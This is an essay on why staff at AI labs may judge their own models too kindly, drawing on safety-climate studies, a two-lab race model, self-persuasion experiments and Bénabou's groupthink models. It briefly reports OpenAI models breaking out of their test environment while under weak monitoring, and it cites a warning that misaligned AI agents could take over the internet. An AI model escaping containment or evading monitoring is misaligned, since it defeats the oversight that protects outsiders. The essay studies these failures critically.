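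Beus and colleagues found that perceived management commitment to safety predicted injuries more consistently than any other part of safety climate they examined, which is the result most relevant to AI companies. The questionnaires cover whether managers care about safety, not whether employees believe that the company's success is good for the world. This research therefore supports commitment to safety but provides little evidence about mission commitment as such. It also mostly concerns fairly common injuries to workers, while a lab's worst failures would be rare and would mostly harm other people.

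### A mission to be safe and a mission to win

High-reliability organizations aren't devoted only to safety either. An aircraft carrier exists to fly planes, and its crew wants to fly them. But a crash on deck stops the flying at once and may kill members of the crew, so flying and avoiding accidents usually call for the same behavior. An AI lab benefits from an early release within weeks, while the harm may come much later and fall on outsiders. A lab also has to worry about faster rivals, which air traffic controllers don't have.

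*Doing No Harm*, a 2010 paper on health care by Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick, argues that a safety culture begins with actions that single out safety and focus attention on it. A general sense of doing good isn't enough, since nearly everyone in a hospital already has that. Staff learn what matters from what their managers praise, pay for and interrupt. To be safe, a company has to reward people for false alarms as well as real ones, because nobody knows beforehand which is which. But a company that wants to win will see each false alarm as time lost to a competitor.

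Both missions usually encourage careful work, since customers also prefer systems that behave well. The missions conflict when a safety concern threatens to delay a release. According to a *New York Times* investigation, published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's models broke out of their test environment. The employees worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

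Pachocki's explanation was that OpenAI had underestimated the model. The emails make this look incomplete, because at least two people had seen the weakness and reported it. The employees did what the sailor with the lost tool did, and the executives kept to the schedule. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, but this case suggests that worried staff protect a company only if someone with authority is willing to accept delays to act on their warnings.

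If Zarkesh is right about competitive altruism at Anthropic, the two goals are especially hard to separate there, because speed counts as a safety measure. An employee who asks for another month of tests has to argue against colleagues who also cite safety as their reason. A sailor on an aircraft carrier rarely has to do this.

### When competition decides

Joe Benton worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August 2026, then announced that he was joining METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes many of his former colleagues as terrified of what they are building. He writes that they want to do right by the world but feel that their companies are trapped in a race. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He says little about self-deception.

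Benton blames competition, which he says pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". He includes Anthropic. It hadn't had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, but he thinks that was partly luck. If so, a better safety record isn't good evidence that more committed staff made the company safer.

A simple model shows how competition could have this effect. Two labs each decide whether to run two more months of safety tests. The lead is worth 10 units, and a lab that skips the tests while its rival runs them is sure to get it. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of getting it. Each lab that skips the tests adds 3 units of expected harm, which both labs count as a loss.

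| | The rival tests | The rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab tests** | 5 | −3 |
| **This lab skips** | 7 | −1 |

The lab does better by skipping testing, whether or not its rival tests. The rival is in the same position, so both skip and get −1 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had tested. This happens even though both labs judge the risk correctly and care about it.

In this model a lab skips the tests whenever half the value of the lead is greater than the harm it counts from skipping. Staff who care more about the public might count that harm as 6 units instead of 3. With the lead worth 10, half its value is 5, so their lab would test even if its rival didn't, and commitment would protect safety. But the same staff might also think the world would gain more from their leadership and value the lead at 14. Half of that is 7, so the lab would skip the tests again. Commitment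 can therefore make a lab more or less likely to test, while money raises the value of a lead whether or not staff believe in the mission.

In a real race, a company can lose customers because of a bad accident, and it can sometimes delay briefly without losing its lead. Those facts make testing more attractive than it looks in the table, and may explain why labs sometimes wait.

Former OpenAI employees describe the pressure in similar terms. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), one calls the contest to have the best model every quarter a "crazy, cut-throat race" that requires companies to focus on what they already know how to do. Another recalls some willingness in theory to pursue other research, but says it was very difficult to get resources for it. People who did it felt like second-class citizens. They were talking about research in general,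 not safety, but a safety team that needs computing power and staff faces the same competition for resources.

This gap between what a company endorses and what it supports predates the current race. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring ethical principles into technology companies' products. The companies' policies often had little connection with daily practice or results. Launches took priority. Ethical problems were hard to express in the metrics that determined rewards, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on. Workers who raised problems took a personal risk, especially those from marginalized backgrounds.

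Those interviews predate most frontier safety frameworks. These companies now have formal rules for testing dangerous models, which may have reduced the obstacles. But the interviews describe committed people who achieved little because of how their employers had arranged the work, and the emails at OpenAI suggest that this can still happen.

Coxon noticed another attitude that fits the incentives account. In a passage from *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon describes an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted the race and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible. People in that state can keep working there without believing that their company is saving the world, as long as they believe it will carry on without them.

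Benton does think people can change the incentives. He would count just holding AI progress at its present pace as a success, and he is optimistic about the technical means of doing so. The obstacles he sees are a lack of political will and the threat of antitrust claims against companies that agree to slow down. In the model, a rule that forced both labs to test would leave each better off, and committed staff should welcome it. If they resisted a fair and enforceable rule, competition alone couldn't explain why.

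### Where the accounts disagree

All three accounts can explain why a worried researcher helps to release a risky model. They make different predictions about other cases.

| What happens | If commitment distorts judgment | If commitment protects safety | If incentives decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed staff have no financial stake | They still judge their own lab too kindly | They still look harder for problems than other people do | They judge more strictly than colleagues who hold shares |
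| Staff leave | They come to see risks that they had explained away | Their view of the risks changes little | Their view changes as they stop depending on the company |
| A rival pulls ahead | The most committed staff find new reasons to accept risk | Committed labs keep to their limits | Every lab accepts more risk, whatever its staff believe |
| A safeguard would cost a lab its lead | Staff argue that the mission rules it out | Committed labs accept it and others refuse | Labs refuse unless rivals have to do the same |

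Bengio's account of himself supports the idea that people can be biased without a stake in a lab. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay who does hold Anthropic equity also admits to many biases from other sources, including their social environment, a stable high-status job and a wish not to hurt people's feelings, but feels sure that the value of the equity contributes only "a tiny tiny fraction". People are poor judges of what biases them, so this is weak evidence. The comment also shows that shares are too narrow a measure of incentives. A volunteer with no equity may still want to keep friends, status and access to secrets, and those wishes can be hard to distinguish from belief in the mission.

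Departures are hard to interpret because people often leave after their views have changed. Zarkesh's doubts, for example, began before he resigned and grew afterwards. Benton gives no sign that leaving changed his estimate of the danger, and he reports that people who stayed share his fears. A fairer test would be to record employees' risk estimates before anyone resigned, then follow people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a move abroad. Carlsmith's case allows a test of the effect of joining, because his earlier views are on record. If he later changes his mind about something only insiders can see, he may have learned something new. Sudden optimism that the world can agree to slow down would be more suspicious.

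To test the influence of pay and competition, researchers would need to see the same people judge similar models under different conditions. They could compare a lab's decisions in the weeks after a rival's launch with its decisions in quieter periods, or employees' judgments shortly before and after they sell their shares. Greater leniency after a rival's launch wouldn't prove that incentives decide everything, because people committed to the mission would also see a more urgent need to catch up. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart only if the most committed people reacted more strongly than colleagues with the same pay.

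Carlsmith credits Anthropic with taking expensive steps in the past to avoid pushing the frontier forward. But OpenAI also paused training on Astra for two weeks, according to thezvi, so the lab with the strongest reputation for commitment isn't the only one willing to bear some cost. Comparisons between labs also have to allow for the fact that a company with plenty of cash and a comfortable lead can afford a longer pause than one that is struggling.

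## Whether arguing for a project changes what its advocates believe

People who speak for an AI company mostly agreed with it before they took the job, so their confidence can't show whether speaking for it changed their minds. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning each person a side to argue, then measuring what people privately believe. Any gap between the sides must then come from the assignment or from chance. Most of these experiments have found self-persuasion, a shift in people's beliefs towards the position they have to argue for. It is less clear how large the shift is among skilled people who have something to lose by being wrong.

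### Debaters with no choice of side

Competitive debaters are good at arguing and badly want to win, so they resemble a company's advocates more closely than most people in laboratory studies do. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. Organizers announce a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, and randomly assign each team to propose or oppose it. The debaters get 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up, then debate for about an hour. Schwardmann and colleagues questioned them at the start of the tournament and just before and just after each debate, covering 19 motions in all.

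The surveys measured three outcomes. For factual beliefs, debaters estimated the probability that certain statements were true, using statements whose truth would help one side. One was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. For confidence, debaters estimated the chance that proposers would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. The question excluded their own debate so that their answers would reflect the strength of the case rather than their own skill. Debaters also divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched a side of the motion.

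At the start of the tournament, proposers and opposers held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, proposers rated facts that helped their side as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than opposers did. They were also 5.9 points more confident than opposers that the proposing side would win in other debates. The two groups' donations hardly differed.

The first two gaps are each about a quarter of a standard deviation. If beliefs followed a bell curve, a random proposer would lean further towards the motion than a random opposer about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The two sides' beliefs therefore overlap a lot, but the gap in factual beliefs was still larger than the 4.6-point gap between debaters whose own politics fitted the motion and those whose politics didn't. Debaters are a fairly liberal group, so politics would probably matter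 more among the general public.

The effect, averaged over all three outcomes, was about 21% of the average in seven earlier laboratory studies, or about 28% if donations are left out. The laboratory figures may be too high, because journals prefer striking results and researchers may have picked topics that left plenty of room for bias. The effect also varied widely between motions. The shift in factual beliefs was more than three times the average for the motion on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, but there was little or no shift for some other motions.

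The debaters' views did not clearly converge after an hour of hearing the other side. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to 5.1 points and the gap in confidence, measured afterwards only online, rose from 6.9 to 7.9, but neither change was statistically significant. The debaters had evidently been listening, since those online could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side, up from 2.8. The political gap in factual beliefs fell from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the gap between assigned sides lasted because debaters had to keep defending their side, while the political gap shrank because many of them were arguing against their own politics. In a follow-up on the second day of the online tournaments, they still found a gap of about 4 points in factual beliefs.

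The more experienced debaters were less biased in their factual beliefs, with a gap of 4 points compared with about 10 among the less experienced half. But they were just as biased in their confidence, and so were the debaters who had won the most. This matters for AI companies because a belief such as "our strategy is the right one" is more like confidence in a case than an estimate of a survey result. An expert might get every benchmark score right and still overrate the argument for releasing the model.

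Debaters evidently expect this bias in each other, but knowing about it didn't prevent it either. The tournaments' judges, who are experienced debaters, predicted the online gap in confidence almost exactly and overestimated the gap in factual beliefs.

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people come to believe what they argue for. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people reason largely to persuade others, and convince themselves as a by-product, because they collect arguments for one side and then forget how they collected them. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers think self-deception is useful because a person who believes a claim is better at persuading others of it.

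There is some support for both. Before each debate, debaters had thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs, assuming nothing else influenced both the arguments and the beliefs. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their side also scored slightly higher, though that result could easily be due to chance.

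### What a wrong answer cost

Schwardmann and colleagues paid debaters for accurate answers about facts and their confidence, to discourage them from saying whatever suited their side. A debater who reports a probability *r* wins a prize with a chance of 1 − (*R* − *r*)², where *R* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Debaters have the best chance of winning when they report the probability they actually believe.

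If someone believes a statement is 60% likely to be true, honestly reporting 60% gives them a chance of winning the prize of 0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.76. Reporting 70% gives 0.6 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.75. The exaggeration lowers the chance of winning by 0.01, which is the square of the 10-point error. The prize at the online tournaments was either 5 or 50 euros, so the exaggeration cost 5 or 50 cents on average.

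| Error in the reported probability | Cost with a 5-euro prize | Cost with a 50-euro prize |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | less than 1 cent | 6 cents |
| 10 points | 5 cents | 50 cents |
| 20 points | 20 cents | 2 euros |
| 30 points | 45 cents | 4.50 euros |

The larger prize made no clear difference. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but the estimate of this drop was too imprecise to rule out chance.

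The tenfold increase is small in money terms, from 5 cents to 50 cents. The 7-point gap between the sides also puts each side typically about 3.5 points from the middle, where an error costs almost nothing. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated the cost in another way, by comparing the debaters with judges who answered the same questions but had no side to argue. The debaters won the prize less often, which cost them about 19 cents or 2 euros. That is still modest, and some of it may reflect other differences between judges and debaters.

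A larger prize also affects an honest mistake differently from a deliberate exaggeration. Someone who has come to believe that 70% is right expects that answer to pay best, so a larger prize helps only if it makes that person think again. The debaters had five minutes for the survey and couldn't look anything up. The result therefore shows that a few euros didn't make people correct themselves on the spot, but they might do so if a mistake could end their careers.

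The payment rule would be an even weaker incentive for accuracy in the estimates that matter most in a safety judgment. With a 50-euro prize, understating the risk of a catastrophe as 0.08% instead of 0.3%, as in the earlier example, would cost a forecaster about a fortieth of a cent. To reward staff for accurate forecasts of rare disasters, a company would need a rule that penalizes such errors far more heavily.

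### Lawsuits and job interviews

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review earlier evidence from bargaining experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*. Pairs of students played the plaintiff and the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a real judge had awarded. They then had half an hour to settle, and delay cost both sides legal fees. Plaintiffs' guesses were, on average, almost twice as high as defendants', even though good guesses earned a reward. The further apart the guesses were, the less likely the pair was to settle.

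In one version, some pairs learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence. Their guesses were much closer together, by nearly a standard deviation. People who know their side seem to read the evidence with that side in mind. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, other researchers repeated the experiment exactly in 2019 and found an effect about half as large, but still considerable.

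This finding is discouraging for AI companies, where nearly everyone who reads a test result already knows whose model it is. Auditors have the same problem, because they know who is paying them before they examine the accounts. A lab could still ask evaluators to write down their estimates before it tells them who will have to argue for release.

People may be less biased by arguing a case if they also list its weaknesses. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) ran the lawsuit exercise with 49 pairs of business students. They told 23 of the pairs that people in disputes tend to overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list theirs. Only one of these pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $4,700 in these pairs, compared with $21,800 in the others.

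In an earlier experiment, telling people about the bias had not reduced it. They expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. The numbers in the new experiment are small, and the students had less invested in their case than a company has in a model it has spent a year building. Still, requiring people to write down specific weaknesses appears to work better than a general warning, and it takes very little effort.

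*Deception and self-deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) found that just expecting to persuade someone can make people overconfident, even if they have no case to prepare, unlike debaters and litigants. Participants took an intelligence test in groups of four. After the test, some learned that they would be interviewed face to face and could earn 15 euros by convincing the interviewer that they had come in the top two. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of having done so, with a reward for accuracy. Those who expected an interview rated their chances about 6 points higher than those who didn't.

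Schwardmann and van der Weele then tested whether confidence improves how others rate a person. They showed each participant a colored ball that hinted at the result and was right three times out of four, so some people got encouraging news by luck. These people were more confident, and interviewers rated them more highly, even compared with others who made the same claim about themselves, so something in their voice or manner must have helped.

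If that also holds outside the laboratory, AI companies have a commercial reason to prefer advocates who believe what they say, because investors, customers and recruits would find them more convincing than advocates who are pretending. But their belief also makes these advocates less suitable for judging whether the company's model is safe.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance when they expected to have to persuade others. When participants could choose what to learn about their results, their choices brought them more good news. The rise in confidence was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. But even a slight bias in what people choose to learn could matter at a lab if it leads staff to skip a revealing test.

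### What failed to replicate, and what held

Older research relied heavily on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a boring task was fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. The usual explanation is that the students paid $20 had reason enough to lie, so they had no need to change their minds.

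Later researchers varied choice instead of money. In a method called induced compliance, they asked people to write an essay against their own views and reminded only some of them that they were free to refuse. According to the theory, people who freely chose to write the essay should change their minds more, because they can't blame the experimenter for it.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the students read that their university was considering raising tuition fees. One group wrote arguments for the increase after a reminder that they could refuse, and another wrote the same arguments because the experimenter told them to. A third group suggested other policies for the university.

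| Group | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change since an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, free to refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for it, on instruction | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about something else | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Contrary to the prediction, students who could refuse ended up no more favorable to the increase than those who followed instructions, although they reported feeling freer. But arguing for the increase did make students more favorable to it, by between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation compared with writing about something else. Most students still opposed it, but a little less strongly.

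Critics objected that even the students who followed instructions had felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. In reply, *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) pointed to nine earlier studies that reported their results as support for the theory even though the equivalent group had felt freer still. It also showed that most earlier experiments had only 10 to 25 people in each group. The 1983 study that the new project took as its model had 10 per group and reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, which is implausibly large.

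It is less clear why the essays worked. Students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable than those who wrote about something else, as the theory predicts. But the most uncomfortable among them ended up less favorable to the policy, which is hard to explain if discomfort changed their minds. Vaidis and colleagues think the students may have persuaded themselves by coming up with arguments. Some may also have wanted to sound consistent, since they earned nothing for accuracy. The debating results are therefore better evidence of a change in belief.

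Without a choice effect, self-persuasion inside a company might affect people who are told to promote a product as well as those who volunteer. The views of a researcher assigned to draft a launch announcement might shift just as much as those of an enthusiast who asked to write it.

### Alarm about AI and confidence in one's own lab

Lab leaders usually argue in public that AI is dangerous and that their own company should build it. If people come to believe what they argue, a leader who does this for years should become both more alarmed about AI and more confident in the company. Alarm about AI in general is therefore weak evidence that someone judges their own company's models strictly.

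Dario Amodei's essays clearly combine the two arguments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and called for slower progress. He also wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit", and that if nobody built AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would control it. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he admitted to many mistakes but concluded that "our track record validates the overall strategy". He acknowledged that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. He said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be made safe.

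The case for a company like Anthropic depends on the risks of AI being serious but manageable. If AI were harmless, the world wouldn't need an especially careful company to build it, and if disaster were nearly certain, no company should build it. Someone who often makes this case might therefore drift towards a middle estimate of the risk, whether their first estimate was higher or lower. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei described grave risks and also warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. This position is what we would expect from self-persuasion, but also from someone who had looked at the evidence and found the risk to be serious and manageable.

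Other explanations fit the essays at least as well. Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so his alarm can't have come from promoting the company. He probably helped to found it because he already held both views. He also now calls for a slowdown, though he thinks such calls made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Years of arguing for Anthropic evidently haven't stopped him from changing his mind about the pace of AI, although he hasn't changed it about whether Anthropic should be building AI.

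Advocates' beliefs may also be explained by their financial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but argues that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Neither point settles what caused his beliefs, because a leader with a large stake in a company generally also has to argue for it, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

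Studying people who have only one of the two motives would help separate their effects. A spokesperson without shares has to defend the company but gains little if its value rises, while an investor who never speaks in public has money at stake but doesn't have to defend the company. If self-persuasion matters, the spokesperson's confidence should grow more than that of colleagues with equally little at stake. If money matters more, the investor should be more biased than the spokesperson.

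Even if Amodei has persuaded himself of both claims, the effect on a particular safety judgment is uncertain. Alarm about AI would make him more suspicious of a new model, and confidence in Anthropic would make him more trusting of the company's tests and safeguards. The debating results don't show which effect would be stronger. Motions that greatly shifted factual beliefs weren't especially likely to greatly shift confidence.

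### From debaters to lab staff

No experiment has tested self-persuasion among AI lab staff. Unlike debaters, who are assigned a side, lab staff choose their employer, so a survey showing that they trust their company couldn't separate the effect of arguing for it from the beliefs that led them to join.

The debating results give a rough sense of scale. Each side shifted by about as much as a move from 50% to 53.5%, which multiplies the odds by 1.15. If arguing for a release reduced an evaluator's odds of catastrophe by the same factor, an estimate of 0.3% would fall to about 0.26%. The company in the example could accept no more than 0.1%, so it would still have to hold the model back. Getting below that limit would take about eight successive shifts of this size.

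An advocate who spends years making the same case might accumulate that many. Nobody knows whether this happens, because the debating study followed people only until the next day and most of the other studies ended within about an hour. Lab staff also have much more at stake in their position than debaters do. But they know far more about their models than debaters know about a motion they heard 15 minutes earlier, and real events sometimes prove them wrong. Even a small shift may matter when the evidence is close to the limit, since an estimate of 0.11% would fall to just under 0.1%.

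The nearest evidence from ordinary working life comes from finance. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research showing that financial advisers invest their own money in the same underperforming funds they earn commissions for selling. Before the 2008 crash, mortgage salespeople also did worse on their own property investments than people outside the business. Both groups lost their own money, so they weren't just fooling their customers. But they may have gone into sales because they were already optimistic, and the same problem makes lab staff hard to study.

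A lab could run the missing experiment before a release decision. It would randomly assign some staff to write the case for releasing the model and others to write the case for waiting, then privately ask everyone how likely specific problems are, choosing problems that later tests would confirm or rule out. With one answer per person, the lab would need about 250 people on each side to reliably detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. Most safety teams are smaller than that, but several labs could pool their results, or one lab could repeat the exercise over many releases.

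## How shared optimism spreads through an organization

The experiments on self-persuasion measured how arguing a case affected each person's own beliefs, and mostly found small shifts. Inside a company, people also respond to how their colleagues react to bad news. Economic models suggest that this can make a group more optimistic than its members would be working alone. A company can also fill up with optimists without anyone fooling themselves, because people like to work with others who already agree with them.

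### Hope, dread and bad news

People often avoid information, even though in standard economic theory it never makes them worse off, because they can disregard it. *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs* (Bénabou, 2015) describes a study of 700 people who had a parent with the gene for Huntington's disease, which destroys physical and mental abilities and shortens life. As their symptoms worsened, clinicians put their probability of disease as high as 99%, but their own estimates stayed close to 40% on average. Fewer than 5% took the fully accurate genetic test. Participants also made much the same decisions about retirement and money as people who were at no risk, so they weren't just pretending to be optimistic.

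According to Bénabou, people enjoy looking forward to a good outcome and suffer while they wait for a bad one, so false hope has some value to them. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models several such people working on one project. The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the word "groupthink" in the 1970s with his studies of disastrous policy decisions. In Bénabou's model, groupthink occurs when people harm their group by collectively denying bad news.

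Everyone in the model receives the same signal about the project, which is good news with probability *q* and otherwise bad. Each person can accept bad news or find a way to ignore it, at a mental cost *m*. Each then decides whether to work on the project (*e* = 1) or stop (*e* = 0), and working costs *c*. While they wait for the result, they feel hope or dread in proportion to what they expect, with a weight *s*. Finally, each person receives

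θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

Here θ is the value of the project (θH after good news and θL after bad news), α is the share of the outcome that depends on a person's own effort, and δ is the weight used to discount later payoffs.

### When denial is contagious

Suppose two teams share a project. Each team that continues adds 5 to each team's payoff if the project is sound and subtracts 10 if it isn't. In Bénabou's notation, α is ½, θH is 10 and θL is −20. Hope and dread have a weight of 0.6, and for simplicity there is no discounting and no cost of working or ignoring news.

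Both teams now receive bad news. A team that ignores it believes that the project is sound and that the other team will also continue, so it looks forward to a gain of 10. That hope is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6.

| | The other team stops | The other team carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **This team faces the facts and stops** | 0 | −16 |
| **This team ignores the news and carries on** | −4 | −14 |

If the other team stops, a team does better by facing the facts. If the other team carries on, a team that faces the facts still loses 10, and dreading that loss takes away another 6, for a total of −16. A team that ignores the news loses 20 but gains 6 from hope while it waits, for a total of −14. Each team therefore does best by copying the other. It is stable for both teams to face the facts, which gives them 0 each, and also for both to ignore them, which gives them −14 each.

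To see why denial spreads, let λ be the probability that the others face the facts. With the simplifications above, a person who ignores bad news gains

(1 + *s*)αθL + *s*[θH − θL + (1 − α)λθL]

The first part is the loss from working on a bad project, and the second is the gain in hope. In the example this comes to 2 − 6λ, so a team ignores the news if it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that the other team will face it.

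The behavior of others enters only through the last term, (1 − α)λθL. When θL is negative, other people's denial does harm. This makes the truth worse and harder to accept, so denial spreads. When θL is positive, colleagues who ignore bad news keep doing useful work. This makes the truth less painful, so others have less reason to deny it. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. It requires no pressure to conform, and nobody has to infer anything from what others do, since they all saw the same signal.

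The result depends on how much weight hope and dread carry. With a weight below 0.5, the teams would always face the facts, and above 1 they would always ignore them. The example assumes that people fully believe the good news they tell themselves. People who know they would remember good news whether or not they had received it can hope only for an average outcome. Shared denial is then stable only if good news comes at least eight times in nine. An organization with a long run of successes is therefore more exposed to shared denial than one that is used to failure.

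Denial is also more tempting when each person has less control over the outcome. A single team in charge of the whole project would get 0 by facing bad news and −14 by ignoring it. Suppose the project is instead divided among ten teams, each of which adds 1 to everyone's payoff or subtracts 2 from it. A team that ignores the news loses only 2 more through its own choice and gains 6 in hope. Every team therefore ignores the news, whatever the others do, and each ends up with −14.

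Most employees of a large AI company are more like the ten teams than the single team. They have little influence over any one release, while their shares, careers and reputations depend on the company. Bénabou expects groupthink in groups whose members share a fate and can't easily leave, and in new-technology ventures that usually succeed but carry a small risk of disaster. Good engineers can leave an AI lab more easily than most people can leave their jobs, which should make groupthink less likely. But resigning wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe that affected everyone.

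The same reasoning might apply between companies. If a rival's recklessness could harm the whole world, expecting it to continue makes the danger more painful to admit. Yet many lab employees say both that their rivals are reckless and that AI may kill everyone, so they can evidently live with considerable dread. Any denial is probably about something narrower, such as whether their own company's plan is working.

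People can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. In another version of the model, nobody distorts what they learn, but people dislike learning their fate early and can choose not to. When colleagues go ahead without looking, they add to the risk that everyone bears, which makes the truth more frightening, so fewer people want to know it. A team that sees others skip an awkward safety test may therefore become less willing to run its own.

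### Why beliefs pass down from leaders

Staff usually suffer more from their leaders' mistakes than leaders do from the mistakes of any one employee. Workers may lose their jobs if managers misjudge a market, for instance, but one overly enthusiastic worker does managers little harm. In Bénabou's model, people's attitude to bad news depends most on the attitude of those whose mistakes can hurt them most, so beliefs spread mainly from leaders to staff.

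Suppose one of the two teams is the leaders, and the staff's decision affects them only a tenth as much as before. Whatever the staff do, the leaders then do better to face bad news if they give hope and dread a weight of 0.6, and to ignore it if the weight is 2. The staff's payoffs haven't changed, so they still do best by copying the leaders. Leaders who care a great deal about hope can therefore lead a whole organization into denial without silencing anyone.

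This matters for AI companies because their chief executives are also their main advocates. Under the model, if a chief executive becomes too optimistic, staff will tend to find bad news harder to accept too. But the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring had clearly not taken their view of the danger from the company's leaders.

### Morale, groupthink and dissent

Ignoring bad news can help a group when the project is merely disappointing. Suppose that each team now gives up 2 to continue, and that its work on a weak project brings 1.2 to each of the two teams. A realistic team stops, because it would give up 2 to gain 1.2 from its own work. If both teams continued, though, each would give up 2 and gain 2.4. Misplaced optimism leaves both better off because it keeps each team doing work that benefits the other.

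Bénabou calls this group morale. Denial raises the group's average welfare only when (δ + *s*)θL is greater than *c* + *m*/δ, so work on the weak project must still be worth its cost to the group. When θL is negative, this condition can't hold, and denial is groupthink.

An AI lab needs morale for some of its work, and engineers may be right to stay optimistic through a series of failed training runs. The same habit is dangerous when a safety test gives alarming results, and people would find it hard to drop the habit from one meeting to the next. Bénabou similarly suggests that the "can-do" optimism that helps people start a company becomes dangerous once the company grows and takes on projects that could do serious harm.

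Although people value hope, it doesn't make up for the losses from groupthink. If the news about the dangerous project is good nine times in ten, and the teams know they tend to ignore bad news, they can never fully trust good news, so they enjoy it less.

| | Good news (90%) | Bad news (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both teams always face the facts** | 16 | 0 | 14.4 |
| **Both teams ignore bad news** | 14.2 | −15.8 | 11.2 |

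Before any news arrives, each team would give up as much as 3.2 units to ensure that both face the facts. This gives an organization a reason to protect dissenters in advance, for example through rules that shield whistle-blowers.

The same people may feel differently once the bad news has come and they have committed themselves. By then, a dissenter who brings up the news can't save the project and only turns 4.2 units of hope into 12 units of dread, so colleagues will refuse to listen, or may punish the dissenter. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Treating dissenters this way also does harm earlier, because people find it easier to ignore bad news when they expect nobody to remind them of it.

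A warning before the teams commit could still save them, but only if it reaches both. If a dissenter persuades just one team to stop, that team ends up slightly worse off, at −16 instead of −15.8, because it now dreads what the other team is about to do. At an AI company, a worried evaluator who convinces only close colleagues might make them unhappier without changing the release.

### How well the evidence fits

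There is decent evidence that people take good news about their own group more seriously than bad news. In *We Are The Champions!*, Cacault and Grieder (2015) assigned people to groups at random, so nobody had joined one out of admiration for it. The groups took an intelligence test, and members then estimated how well the rest of their group had done compared with another group. They were overconfident about their group, even though their own scores didn't count. Information about the results reduced this bias only slowly, because they gave more weight to news that favored their group.

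People who act on a hope don't always believe it will come true. Seybert and Bloomfield (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, told people what proportion of the cards in a deck were desirable, then asked them to judge the odds of drawing one and to place a bet. They bet too heavily on the cards they wanted, yet judged the odds accurately. An AI lab that spends heavily on a risky model may likewise have staff who privately judge the risks accurately. Anyone who saw only the spending could wrongly conclude that the staff had reassuring information.

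For whole organizations, Bénabou relies mainly on case studies. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held an average of 58% of their pension savings in its shares, and most never sold. That suggests they believed in the company and weren't just afraid to contradict their bosses. Fear of speaking up also can't explain why Enron's chief executive ignored a confidential warning from a vice president. Inertia may explain some of the pension holdings, though, and researchers tend to study companies like Enron because they failed. Investigators also blamed optimistic thinking at NASA for the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*.

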